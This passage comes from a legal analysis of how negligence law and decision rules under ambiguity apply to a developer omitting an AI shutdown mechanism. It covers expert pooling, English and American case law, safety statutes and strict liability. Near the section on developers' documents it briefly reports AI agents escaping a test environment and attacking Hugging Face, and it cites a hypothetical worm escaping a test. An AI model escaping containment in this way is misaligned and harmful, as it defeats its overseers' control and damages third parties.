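The smooth ambiguity model needs a penalty for large expected losses. A simple choice is to square each expected loss before averaging, so that a loss twice as large counts four times as much. The court then requires the mechanism if

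B² < (0.1² + 10² + 1,000²) / 3,

or if B is below about $577 million.

The table shows the result under each rule for a $200 million mechanism and a $600 million one. The last column shows the weight a court would have to put on the high expert, with the rest on the low expert, to reach the same limit by ordinary averaging.

| Rule | Highest cost required | Omitting a $200 million mechanism | Omitting a $600 million mechanism | Equivalent weight on the high expert |
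|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | $100,000 | No breach | No breach | 0% |
| Median or geometric mean | $10 million | No breach | No breach | 1% |
| Expected value, equal weights | $337 million | Breach | No breach | 34% |
| Minimax regret | $500 million | Breach | No breach | 50% |
| Smooth ambiguity, squared losses | $577 million | Breach | No breach | 58% |
| Maxmin expected utility | $1 billion | Breach | Breach | 100% |
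| Alpha-maxmin | About α × $1 billion | Breach if α is above 0.2 | Breach if α is above 0.6 | α |
| Maximin | $0 | No breach | No breach | None |

The smooth ambiguity figure is the least stable of these, because squaring makes it depend on losses the mechanism does not affect. If the other routes to catastrophe added $10 billion to the expected loss either way, the limit would fall from $577 million to about $347 million, close to the ordinary average.

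### Why averaging is already cautious

All the rules except maximin agree unless the mechanism costs between $100,000 and $1 billion, so the court has to choose among them only when the cost is in that range.

The high expert accounts for $333 million of the $337 million average. If the other two had both called the mechanism useless, the limit would have fallen by only about 1%. A court that averages will require the developer to spend up to 34 times what the middle expert considers worthwhile, even if the court has no aversion to ambiguity. Switching to maxmin expected utility only triples that limit. In this case, the choice between two kinds of average matters more than the choice between averaging and guarding against the worst estimate.

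Weisbach describes the same effect in Farber's work on discount rates, which convert future benefits into present values. A benefit of $100 million in 200 years is worth about $1.9 million today at a rate of 2%, but less than $900 at 6%. The average of these two values is just under $1 million, which corresponds to a single rate of about 2.35%, well below the 4% midpoint of the two rates. Since correctly averaging the present values already gives so much weight to the lower rate, Weisbach suggests that ambiguity aversion might not change the answer very much.

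A court that averages the experts' estimates is cautious when a substantial minority of them give the high estimate, but much less so when only one does. Suppose one of thirty experts gives it and the other twenty-nine say 1 in 100,000. The average then supports spending up to $43 million, while the limit under maxmin expected utility is still $1 billion, 23 times as much.

### Alpha as a weight

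Under alpha-maxmin, the limit is

α × $1 billion + (1 − α) × $100,000.

Here α acts as a probability, as it does in Farber's climate calculations. A Bayesian who gave the expert with the higher estimate a weight of α and the other expert a weight of 1 − α would reach the same limit.

But a Bayesian and a follower of alpha-maxmin would defend the number differently. In research on combining forecasts, such as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), an expert's weight represents how much the person combining the forecasts trusts that expert. The high expert's weight should fall if cross-examination exposes a mistake in their model. Alpha represents caution, so it would stay the same as long as the high estimate remained in the set of plausible estimates.

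A judge who used a weight of 0.65 would have to explain why the high expert was more likely to be right than wrong. That claim is hard to support in this case, but evidence could bear on it. A judge who used an alpha of 0.65 would have to explain why the developer should pay for that degree of caution, and would have to base the explanation on a source other than the experts, such as a statute or an earlier case.

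### Which average to use

Omitting the $200 million mechanism is a breach under the ordinary average but not under the geometric mean, so a court that averages still has to choose which of the two to use.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the ordinary average over averaging log odds, which is nearly the same as taking the geometric mean when probabilities are very small. Suppose one of the experts has a roughly correct model, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which expert is which. Each then has a one in three chance of being right, so the expected saving is the ordinary average, $337 million, not the geometric mean.

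Commenters on the essay replied that medians and averages of log odds have done better on Metaculus, a forecasting website, at predicting the answers to single yes-or-no questions. But that comparison needs questions whose answers are now known, and nobody can score an estimate of 1 in 10 million that way. One commenter suggested averaging on whatever scale matters for the decision. The Hand formula multiplies probability by loss, so a change from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 matters 100 times as much as a change from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The ordinary average reflects this difference, while the geometric mean treats the two changes alike because each doubles the probability.

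The geometric mean has another drawback in court, because its result can depend on how the lawyers divide the question. Suppose the shutdown mechanism could prevent either a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic, and two experts disagree about which is the greater danger.

| | Cyberattack | Pandemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.101% |
| Second expert | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.101% |
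| Geometric mean | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% if added up, 0.101% if taken from the totals |
| Ordinary average | 0.0505% | 0.0505% | 0.101% either way |

The experts agree on the total, which implies an expected saving of $1.01 billion. If the developer's lawyer asks about each danger separately and adds up the geometric means, the expected saving falls to $200 million, and omitting a $600 million mechanism is no longer a breach. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that ordinary averaging is immune to this manipulation because the combined probability of an event depends only on the probability each expert gives it.

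They still think ordinary averaging has a procedural justification but not an epistemic one. It can represent the experts' opinions fairly, but it may not make proper use of the information behind them, even if better experts get more weight. Each expert's weight also has to be the same for every event. If a court gave one expert more weight on cyberattacks and another more weight on pandemics, the combined probabilities might not add up correctly.

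According to Dietrich and List, geometric averaging suits experts who base their opinions on shared information. When each expert has private information, Dietrich and List favour multiplying the probabilities, which can produce a result outside the range of the estimates. Suppose everyone would put the reduction at 1 in 100,000 before seeing any evidence, and two experts then study independent evidence and each arrive at 1 in 1,000. Each body of evidence raises the odds about a hundredfold, so together they raise them about ten thousandfold, to a probability of roughly 9%, whereas any average of the two estimates would be 0.1%.

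*Support for geometric pooling* reports that if experts start from the same beliefs, a weighted average of their opinions with fixed positive weights cannot match what a Bayesian would conclude after hearing them all, except in trivial cases.

A court would therefore need to know where the experts got their information, and it may not be able to find out. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, describe this problem with climate models. The models share many features and are calibrated on related data, so their results are not independent. Nobody can objectively measure how far the results depend on each other, so combining them takes "strong subjective judgements". AI experts also read the same papers and each other's forecasts. Sunstein quotes Keynes's warning that when people who do not trust their own judgment copy the average opinion,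 the result is merely "a conventional judgment".

None of these methods is right for every panel of experts. For the Hand formula, the ordinary average is the most defensible when the experts rely on rival models and one of them may be right. But weighting the experts equally is a strong assumption, since it gives the expert with the highest estimate a one in three chance of being right merely because the court heard three witnesses.

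### When the most worried expert sees the least benefit

So far, the experts have disagreed only about a danger that the mechanism would remove. They might also disagree about the total risk of catastrophe, and this can reverse the effect of ambiguity aversion.

Using the smooth ambiguity model, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) find in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* that an ambiguity-averse person will always pay more to eliminate a risk than someone neutral about ambiguity, because this eliminates the ambiguity too. But if a precaution cuts the probability of a loss by the same amount whichever estimate is right, the ambiguity remains, and aversion to it can make people pay less. People pay for the precaution even if the loss happens anyway, when they can least afford it, and ambiguity-averse people give this more weight because they act as though the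 loss were more likely.

A court that values every dollar equally would ignore that last effect, but the broader lesson still applies. In their general model, ambiguity aversion raises the best level of precaution when the precaution is worth more on the more pessimistic estimates, and lowers it when it is worth less on those estimates. The table shows three possibilities, with the experts in the same order as before.

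| Total risk without the mechanism | Reduction from the mechanism | Limit under equal weights | Limit under maxmin expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million; 1 in 100,000; 1 in 1,000 | All of the risk | $337 million | $1 billion |
| 0.1%; 1%; 10% | 1 in 100,000 on every estimate | $10 million | $10 million |
| 10%; 1%; 0.2% | 1 in 10 million; 1 in 100,000; 1 in 1,000 | $337 million | $100,000 |

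The last row resembles the earlier example of the pessimist and the optimist. The most worried expert thinks the mechanism would hardly help, and the least worried thinks it would halve the risk. Under maxmin expected utility, the court uses the most worried expert's figures because they give the highest expected loss both with and without the mechanism. It therefore values the mechanism at only $100,000 and demands far less of the developer than a court that averages the estimates.

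Under alpha-maxmin, the effect of a higher alpha also reverses. The limit in the last row is about (1 − α) × $1 billion, so a court with an alpha of 0.75 would require up to $250 million, compared with $750 million in the original case. A higher alpha gives more weight to the most alarming view of AI, which leads to more precaution only if the people who hold that view also think the precaution works.

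This pattern is plausible for AI. Someone who expects a superintelligent system to outwit its makers may have little faith in any single safeguard, while someone who mainly fears accidents may think that simple safeguards prevent most of them. Before calling the most pessimistic expert available, a plaintiff should find out what that expert thinks of the precaution.

### Maximin and precautions that only reduce the probability

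Maximin never requires the shutdown mechanism, for the same reason that it never requires the shut-off valve on the water heater. A catastrophe could still happen by another route, so the worst outcome is a $1 trillion loss without the mechanism, and the same loss plus the price of the mechanism with it. Maximin would not require even a mechanism that cost $1 and reduced the probability of catastrophe from 50% to one in a billion.

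Maximin would require the developer to pay any price up to $1 trillion for the mechanism if it blocked every route to catastrophe, but nothing if even a remote possibility of catastrophe remained.

Maximin can also require a precaution that limits the damage. If a mechanism ensured that no catastrophe could cost more than $900 billion, the developer would have to install it if it cost less than $100 billion. But most AI precautions, such as testing, monitoring and security, make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out or limiting its size. A plaintiff suing over the omission of one of these would lose if the court assumed the worst only about the outcome, and would need it to assume the worst about the probability, as it would under maxmin expected utility.

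### A precaution with its own disputed danger

The shutdown mechanism could itself be dangerous. Hospitals, banks and power grids might come to rely on the AI system, and an attacker who gained control of the mechanism could switch the system off everywhere at once. Suppose such an outage would also cost $1 trillion, and that experts say the mechanism would raise the probability of one by between zero and 2 in 1,000. The experts disagree as before about the catastrophe that the mechanism is meant to prevent.

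Under maxmin expected utility, the worst expected loss is still $1 billion if the developer omits the mechanism, but it is now $2 billion plus the mechanism's cost if the developer installs it. The developer should therefore omit the mechanism even if it is free, so the omission is not a breach under this rule, which was previously the most favourable to the plaintiff.

Two other rules, minimax regret and alpha-maxmin, give the same result. If we combine the estimates of the two dangers in every possible way, the largest regret from installing the mechanism is about $2 billion plus its cost, compared with at most $1 billion from omitting it. Under alpha-maxmin, the developer should omit even a free mechanism at any alpha above about 1 in 10,000.

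The expected-value rule depends on how seriously the court takes the new danger. Suppose it gives the estimate of 2 in 1,000 a weight of v and otherwise assumes no added risk. With equal weights on the original three experts, a $200 million mechanism is still worth installing if, in millions of dollars,

337 − 2,000v > 200,

which means a v below about 7%. One eccentric expert among a hundred would not change the verdict. Under maxmin expected utility, that expert would decide the case.

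A small change in the highest estimate could reverse the result again. If engineers made the mechanism more secure and so reduced the highest estimate of the added danger to 0.9 in 1,000, the worst expected loss from installing it would be $900 million plus its cost. The court would then require the mechanism if it cost less than $100 million.

### Experts chosen by the parties

Each side can choose its own witnesses, so the court should expect each to look for the estimates that help it most. The next table returns to the original case and adds a fourth expert, found by the plaintiff in one version and by the developer in the other. The plaintiff's expert puts the reduction at 1 in 100, for a saving of $10 billion, and the developer's puts it at 1 in a trillion, for a saving of $1.

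| Rule | Three experts | Plaintiff adds 1 in 100 | Developer adds 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 |
| Geometric mean | $10 million | $56 million | $178,000 |
| Median | $10 million | $505 million | $5 million |
| Expected value, equal weights | $337 million | $2.8 billion | $253 million |
| Minimax regret | $500 million | $5 billion | $500 million |
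| Smooth ambiguity, squared losses | $577 million | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Maxmin expected utility | $1 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |

On an ordinary average, one very high estimate helps the plaintiff much more than one very low estimate helps the developer. The developer would do better to call many experts, because weighting them equally favors the side that can afford more witnesses. If seven more witnesses agreed with the low expert, the average would fall to about $101 million, and omitting the $200 million mechanism would no longer be a breach.

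With the geometric mean, the developer should instead look for one extremely low estimate. A single expert who puts the reduction at zero brings the geometric mean down to zero, whatever the others estimate. *Average probabilities, not log odds* treats this as an objection to averaging log odds, and notes that a single unreliable source can move the average of many probabilities only by a limited amount. That limit is less reassuring when the loss is $1 trillion, because one person on a panel of a hundred who claimed that the mechanism was certain to prevent a catastrophe would add $10 billion to the average saving.

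Exaggeration by an existing witness has little effect on the median. If the high expert raised the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the median of the original three would stay at $10 million. But adding one witness to a small panel can change the median substantially, as the table shows. The median also doesn't account for how much is at stake if the high expert is right.

Discarding extreme estimates does not always improve the result. A commenter on the essay imagines ten people estimating the chance that a random lottery ticket will win. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, so the average is about 1 in 100, which is far too high. A reply describes ten people estimating the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine calculate from the sequence's length that a match is extremely unlikely. The tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant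 of the virus behind COVID-19 contains it, and says 1 in 10. The estimates could be identical in both cases, so one cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the outlier is foolish or the only informed person in the group.

The court therefore needs a credibility threshold based on the reasons for an estimate, not its size. It could ask what evidence the expert relied on, whether the same method gives sensible answers about dangers with known frequencies, and what would have led the expert to a different figure. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic serves a similar purpose for regulators, but a court must also apply its threshold to low estimates. An expert who says 1 in a trillion claims to know a great deal about how AI systems fail, and should have to support that claim as fully as an expert who says 1 in 100.

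A threshold fits some rules better than others. Under the expected-value rule, a judge who finds the high expert's evidence thin but not worthless can give it less weight. At a weight of 5%, the expert's estimate would add $50 million to the limit. Under maxmin expected utility, the estimate counts in full or not at all. Weisbach describes a compromise by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who start from a best guess and give other models less weight the further they are from it. For example, a court whose best guess was 1 in 100,000 might deduct $300 million from an expert's expected saving for each factor of ten between the expert's estimate and its own. The high expert's $1 billion would then count as $400 million, so omitting the $200 million mechanism would be a breach and omitting the $600 million one would not. This avoids a sharp cut-off, but someone has to justify both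 the best guess and the size of the deduction.

Which experts the court finds credible can matter more than which rule it applies. If the court excludes the high expert from the original three, no rule in the first comparison requires a mechanism that costs more than $10 million, and the developer wins on both the $200 million and the $600 million mechanism. If it excludes the other two instead, every rule except maximin sets the limit at $1 billion, and the developer loses on both.

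## What negligence law lets a court do with an unknown probability

A court can adopt a decision rule only if negligence law allows it, however well the rule suits the evidence. In the United States, negligence law is mostly state law that judges develop case by case. Its most influential summary is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, adopted in 2010 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. State courts can choose whether to follow it.

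### Foreseeable likelihood

Under section 3 of the Restatement, quoted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a person is negligent if they do not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. The primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood that the conduct will cause harm, the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk. These match Hand's P, L and B, but the section contains no instruction to multiply them, and "primary" leaves room for other factors.

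A court decides whether a harm was "foreseeable" by asking what a reasonable developer would have expected before releasing the system. But people can foresee a danger without having any idea how likely it is. Hinton, for example, warns of an AI catastrophe but says nobody knows how to estimate its probability.

Foreseeability also affects who decides the case. Many courts have used it to decide whether the defendant owed a duty at all, a question for the judge, who can end the case before trial. According to Steenson (2023), the Third Restatement excludes foreseeability from the decision about duty. Iowa's Supreme Court took the same approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). *Who Could Have Seen This Coming?* (Sloven, 2015) explains that the court endorsed a general duty of reasonable care and told Iowa courts not to consider foreseeability when deciding whether that duty exists. In a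 state that follows this approach, a developer who calls a catastrophe unforeseeable will usually have to persuade a jury.

### What jurors hear

Jurors seldom hear of the Hand formula. California judges tell them that negligence is doing something a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or failing to do something such a person would do. This instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), does not mention probability or cost. Wisconsin's version, which CALI's *Negligence* reproduces, refers to "an unreasonable risk of injury or damage" without specifying what makes a risk unreasonable. *On Determining Negligence* (Gilles, 2001) describes a large gap between instructions like these and appeals court opinions, which typically interpret negligence as a comparison of costs and benefits.

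Judges may not use the formula much either. The legal scholar Richard Wright claims in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'* that Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two federal appeals judges who endorsed it, never managed to resolve a negligence issue with it.

Kelley and Wendt (2002), in *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence*, list five meanings that scholars have given to the reasonable person standard, only one of which is Hand's. Under the other four, jurors ask whether an ordinary person would have foreseen danger, whether the conduct violated the community's moral values, how a prudent and careful person would have acted, or whether the defendant broke a safety convention that protects people like the plaintiff.

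A jury does not need a probability if it judges breach by whether the defendant departed from industry custom. If every other large developer installs a remote shutdown mechanism, jurors could find that leaving it out was a breach without asking whether the mechanism would have reduced the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. This approach gives no answer when a precaution is so new that nobody has adopted it. Hand also did not let an industry set its own standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), he held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although tugs did not generally carry them.

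Jurors who are told only to consider what a reasonably careful person would do can therefore use any of the decision rules, or none. A judge may reject their verdict only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. In the example of the three experts, one jury might average the estimates and find that omitting the $200 million mechanism was a breach, while another might trust the middle expert and find that it was not. Both verdicts would probably stand. The law allows jurors to act on ambiguity aversion but does not require it, and because they normally give no reasons, their verdict does not show whether they did.

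### Small risks and cheap precautions

English law deals more fully with dangers that are foreseeable but unlikely. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Bessie Stone sued a Manchester cricket club after a ball hit her outside her house. The batsman had driven it over a fence 78 yards away, and she was standing almost 100 yards from him. The Court of Appeal found for her, but the House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision in the club's favour. Lord Porter reasoned that a mere possibility of injury could not be enough for liability, or nobody could safely drive a car or fly an aeroplane. The injury had to be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it.

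The club, unlike an AI developer, had a record from which to estimate the risk. The Privy Council, explaining the earlier decision in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), said that balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting somebody, the club could expect one injury in about 4,700 years. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, but the Privy Council remarked that a mathematician with the data could have worked out a figure in the thousands of years.

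*The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, reported in 1967, arose from a fire in Sydney Harbour. In October 1951, engineers on the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let a large amount of furnace oil overflow into the water. The oil drifted around a wharf where welders were repairing two other ships. The wharf's manager stopped the welding, was advised that it was safe, and let it resume. Two days after the spill, the oil caught fire, probably because a piece of hot metal fell on something flammable floating in it. The fire damaged both ships.

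Oil of this kind is extremely difficult to ignite in the open. The trial judge found that the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have thought a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances, and he concluded that they could not reasonably have foreseen the damage. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from New South Wales, held that a remote risk can still be a real one, and that people need a reason to ignore it. Its judgment distinguishes these cases:

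| How the danger looked beforehand | What a reasonable person does |
|---|---|
| Physically impossible or far-fetched | Ignores it |
| Real but small | Removes it, unless there is a valid reason not to, such as considerable expense |
| Real and substantial | Takes the steps necessary to remove it |

The cricket club had a valid reason for leaving a small risk in place, but the ship's engineers had none. Discharging the oil was an offence and wasted money, and stopping it would have cost nothing. The shipowners therefore won, although nobody had estimated the probability of a fire.

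The Privy Council's approach resembles a worst-case rule with limits. Like Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle, it applies only when the threat is realistic and the precaution costs little, and it does not require a probability. It is closer to maxmin expected utility than to maximin, because it can require a precaution that makes a disaster less likely without ruling it out. Suppose a developer omits a $50,000 test that might have prevented a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the only expert says the test would have reduced the probability by 1 in a trillion. The expected saving is $1, so omitting the test is not a breach under the Hand formula. A court following the Privy Council would ask whether the danger was real and, if so, why a company that could easily afford the test did not run it.

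The rule shares a weakness with Gardiner's version, because calling a danger "real" requires a rough judgment of its probability. When a precaution is expensive, the court also has to weigh the risk against the difficulty of removing it, as under the Hand formula, so the rule would give little guidance on the $200 million mechanism.

For expensive precautions, English judges sometimes favour the plaintiff in another way. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, reports that when they compare costs and benefits, they often require a precaution unless its cost is disproportionately greater than its benefit. This changes the Hand formula to

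B < k × P × L

where k is some number above 1. For example, the average of the three experts' expected savings was $337 million. If k were 3, the developer would have to buy any mechanism that cost less than about $1 billion, the same limit as under maxmin expected utility. But a court would use the same k if the experts agreed exactly on the probability, so this is caution about harm in general and not aversion to ambiguity. Neither English approach binds an American court, though a lawyer could cite both as examples of careful reasoning.

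The harbour litigation also shows how the parties' interests can affect what a court finds foreseeable. The wharf's owners had already lost a suit over the same fire because the judge found that nobody on the ship could have been expected to know the oil would burn on water. Lord Reid explained in the later judgment that the owners might have been reluctant to prove otherwise. If the ship's engineers should have foreseen the fire, so should the wharf's manager, who let the welding resume, and a plaintiff's own negligence was then a complete defence in New South Wales. A company that built its business on an AI system might face a similar difficulty in suing its developer, although most American states now reduce damages for a plaintiff's own negligence instead of always refusing them.

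### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in the United States to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They alleged that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or start a reaction that would convert the planet into an exotic form of matter. A safety group at CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, had concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns".

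The plaintiffs in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (District of Hawaii, 2008) sued over the Large Hadron Collider under the National Environmental Policy Act, not negligence law. The Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. The plaintiffs also invoked Europe's precautionary principle, but the judge dismissed that claim because the principle was not part of American law. She then ruled that she had no jurisdiction because the American contribution was not a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million towards construction, less than 10% of the cost, and had no vote in running the project. She added that the suit reflected "disagreement among scientists" in an extremely complex debate, which Congress had not passed the Act to bring into federal court.

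The appeal failed on other grounds. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), a short, non-precedential decision, the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Standing requires a credible threat of harm, and he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences". Even a ruling in his favour would not have stopped the collider, because CERN controlled it and he had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

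Neither court assessed the physics, though the Ninth Circuit came close to judging the probability when it called the fear speculative. Anyone who sued to stop a developer from releasing an AI system would face the same objection. A suit after a catastrophe would avoid it because the harm would already have happened, but nobody could sue after human extinction.

The legal scholar Eric Johnson suggested in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that a court might have gone further by assessing the reliability of the people and institutions that estimated the risk, even though judges cannot check the physics. In the collider case, a judge could have noticed that CERN's own group had written the safety report, and asked whether anyone without a stake in the project had checked it.

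A small chance of error can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose a safety report puts the probability of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious mistake. If it does, the probability of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The combined probability is then about

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million,

or 100 times the report's figure. A judge might be able to say something useful about the chance of a mistake, by looking at how often similar reports have needed correction. The 1 in 10,000 is harder, because someone still has to estimate the danger if the report is wrong.

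Johnson's proposal suits AI cases, where developers pay many of the people who know most about their systems. But a financial interest does not show that an estimate is wrong, and a court would have to examine critics' interests too. His method helps a judge decide how much weight to give an estimate, so it fits the expected-value rule better than it fits maxmin expected utility.

Judges already do some of this. In federal court, they must exclude expert testimony that is not based on reliable methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that they consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it produces errors and whether the field accepts it. Numerical estimates of AI catastrophe would do badly on the error-rate test, whichever side offered them. If a judge excluded all the numbers, the jury could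 still hear how such a catastrophe might happen and what the precaution would have cost. Jurors could reason as the Privy Council did, but they would have little help deciding whether the defendant should have taken an expensive precaution.

### A developer's own documents

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that negligence law already covers AI developers. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, and no legislature has to extend it to a new technology. In one of the paper's examples, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The paper calls it plausible that the developer would be liable. After agents escaped an OpenAI test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, it is hard to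 call this kind of accident unforeseeable.

Van der Merwe and colleagues are less sure about deliberate misuse. If a criminal uses an AI system to cause harm, courts tend to excuse the developer only when the misuse was unforeseeable. Public warnings from AI experts, and developers' own acknowledgement of the danger, make that harder to argue. But van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", which courts sometimes use to avoid a result they consider unfair. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider the total excessive.

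A developer's risk assessments could be important evidence on several points. Suppose a developer commits in its safety policy to installing a shutdown mechanism before releasing any model that can carry out a major cyberattack without human help. Tests show that a new model can do this, and the developer releases it without the mechanism. The policy shows that the developer foresaw the danger, so the developer could not easily call it far-fetched. The policy also suggests that the developer once thought the mechanism was worth its cost, and the test results show that the condition for installing it had been met.

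The documents would be weaker evidence of P, because a threshold of this kind describes what a model can do, and a model may be able to carry out an attack that nobody ever attempts with it. The developer might also have promised more than reasonable care requires. American courts often let juries consider a company's internal rules, but they do not generally treat those rules as the legal standard, partly because doing so would punish companies for setting themselves high standards. Developers may already have reason to write less down, since Viscusi found that jurors penalised companies for weighing costs against safety. But a developer that did no assessment should not benefit from having no records, since a reasonable developer might have done one.

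Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use precautions that the developer added after the catastrophe to prove that the developer was negligent. A court may admit evidence of them for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. The rule protects companies that learn from accidents and keeps the jury's attention on what the developer knew before release.

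Legislation is making such documents more common. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. This definition quantifies the harm but not its likelihood. New York's legislature also quantified only the harm in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53.

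A court could not get a value of P from these words. A 1 in a million chance of a $1 billion loss is an expected loss of $1,000, and the same chance of a $1 trillion loss is an expected loss of $1 million, so whether the chance is "material" may depend on how far the loss exceeds the statutory minimum. The statutes could still affect a negligence case because, as Van der Merwe and colleagues note, courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The Privy Council thought that *Bolton v Stone* would have gone the other way if playing cricket at the ground had been unlawful. But a developer that failed to publish a required document has not necessarily breached a duty to install a shutdown mechanism.

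### Fair notice

A developer might object that it cannot obey a standard that nobody can state in advance. If it asked its lawyers whether to buy the $200 million mechanism, they would have to say that the answer depends on which experts testify and how the jury combines their estimates. Kelley and Wendt acknowledge that two juries could judge virtually identical conduct differently.

Drivers and doctors face vague standards too, but they can learn from thousands of earlier cases. The jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes expected judges to turn the lessons of jury verdicts into specific rules. Judges cannot do this for catastrophes that happen once or never, although verdicts about smaller AI accidents might gradually settle what testing and security the law requires.

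The objection is weak when a precaution is cheap. A developer knows roughly what a test will cost, and it can see that it should run a $50,000 test against a credible danger of mass deaths without predicting which decision theory a jury will use. It also cannot claim surprise if it ignored a precaution that its own policy promised. The objection is strongest when a precaution is expensive and no statute, industry practice or company policy mentions it. In that case, a legislature could give better notice by requiring the precaution or by saying how courts should treat conflicting estimates.

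### Judicial competence

Another objection is that courts are the wrong place to settle scientific disputes of this size. The judge in Hawaii thought the debate about the collider belonged in the political process, and an agency with its own scientists could study AI more thoroughly than a jury that disbands after one case. Van der Merwe and colleagues would also prefer regulation if they had to choose, but they defend negligence law as a way to fill gaps until effective regulation exists and to supplement it afterwards.

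But once someone has suffered harm and sued, a court has to decide. If it refuses to consider the probability because the science is too difficult, the plaintiff loses, just as if it had found that the precaution was not worth its cost.

A developer could reply that the plaintiff should lose in that situation, because a civil plaintiff must show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. Only the high expert thinks the $200 million mechanism was worth buying, so if the three experts are equally credible, the chance that it was is one in three. On this argument, the plaintiff has not proved a breach. The developer would have to buy a mechanism only if it cost less than the middle expert's figure of $10 million, so the burden of proof would in effect make the court use the median.

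The Restatement's reference to foreseeable likelihood suggests that the plaintiff has to prove what a reasonable developer would have known at the time, rather than the true probability. That includes the fact that credible experts disagreed and what each of them thought. The jury then decides whether a reasonably careful developer with that information would have bought the mechanism. Such a developer would not ignore a one in three chance that the mechanism would save $1 billion on average, just as a careful driver would not ignore a one in three chance that the brakes have failed. On this reading, the burden of proof applies to the evidence about the experts and does not determine how to combine their estimates.

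## Whether strict liability avoids the problem

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. A company that blasts rock with explosives pays for the windows it breaks, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under this rule, the developer that omitted the shutdown mechanism would owe the full cost of the catastrophe, and the court would not have to judge whether the mechanism was worth buying.

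Under strict liability, the developer would still have to judge how likely a catastrophe is. A developer that expects to pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe will spend up to $337 million on the mechanism if it averages the three experts' estimates, up to $1 billion if it follows maxmin expected utility, and no more than $100,000 if it relies only on the lowest estimate. Strict liability therefore moves the choice of decision rule from the court to the developer. This could be an improvement, since a developer usually knows more about its system than a jury does. But the developers most willing to release a dangerous system are probably those who think the danger is small.

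A judge may also need a rough probability of harm to decide whether strict liability applies. American courts reserve it mainly for "abnormally dangerous" activities (called "ultrahazardous" in older cases). Section 20 of the Third Restatement requires that the activity not be in common usage and that it create a foreseeable and "highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The legal scholar Renee Henson argued in *"I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds"* (2024) that courts should treat AI as abnormally dangerous when it causes catastrophic harm. An unlikely harm can meet the test if it is very severe, but the judge still has to decide how unlikely is too unlikely. A legislature could avoid that step by naming the activities itself.

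### An injurer that doubts its own estimate

Economists usually assume that the injurer, the party whose activity may cause harm, knows the probability of an accident. Under that assumption, the injurer takes the same care under strict liability as under negligence. The water-heater company would fit the $10 valve under strict liability to avoid paying for $32 of expected damage, and under negligence to avoid breaching its duty of care.

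Joshua Teitelbaum dropped this assumption in *A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity* (2007), where only the injurer can affect the harm. The injurer has a best estimate of the probability of an accident but does not fully trust it. According to Franzoni's *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity* (2015), the injurer in this model averages the expected result under that estimate with the best outcome (no accident) and the worst (an accident).

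Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, extend the model. They write π for the estimate, δ for the injurer's doubt about it, from 0 to 1, and α for the share of that doubt that goes to the worst outcome. Under strict liability the injurer gives an accident the weight

w = δα + (1 − δ)π

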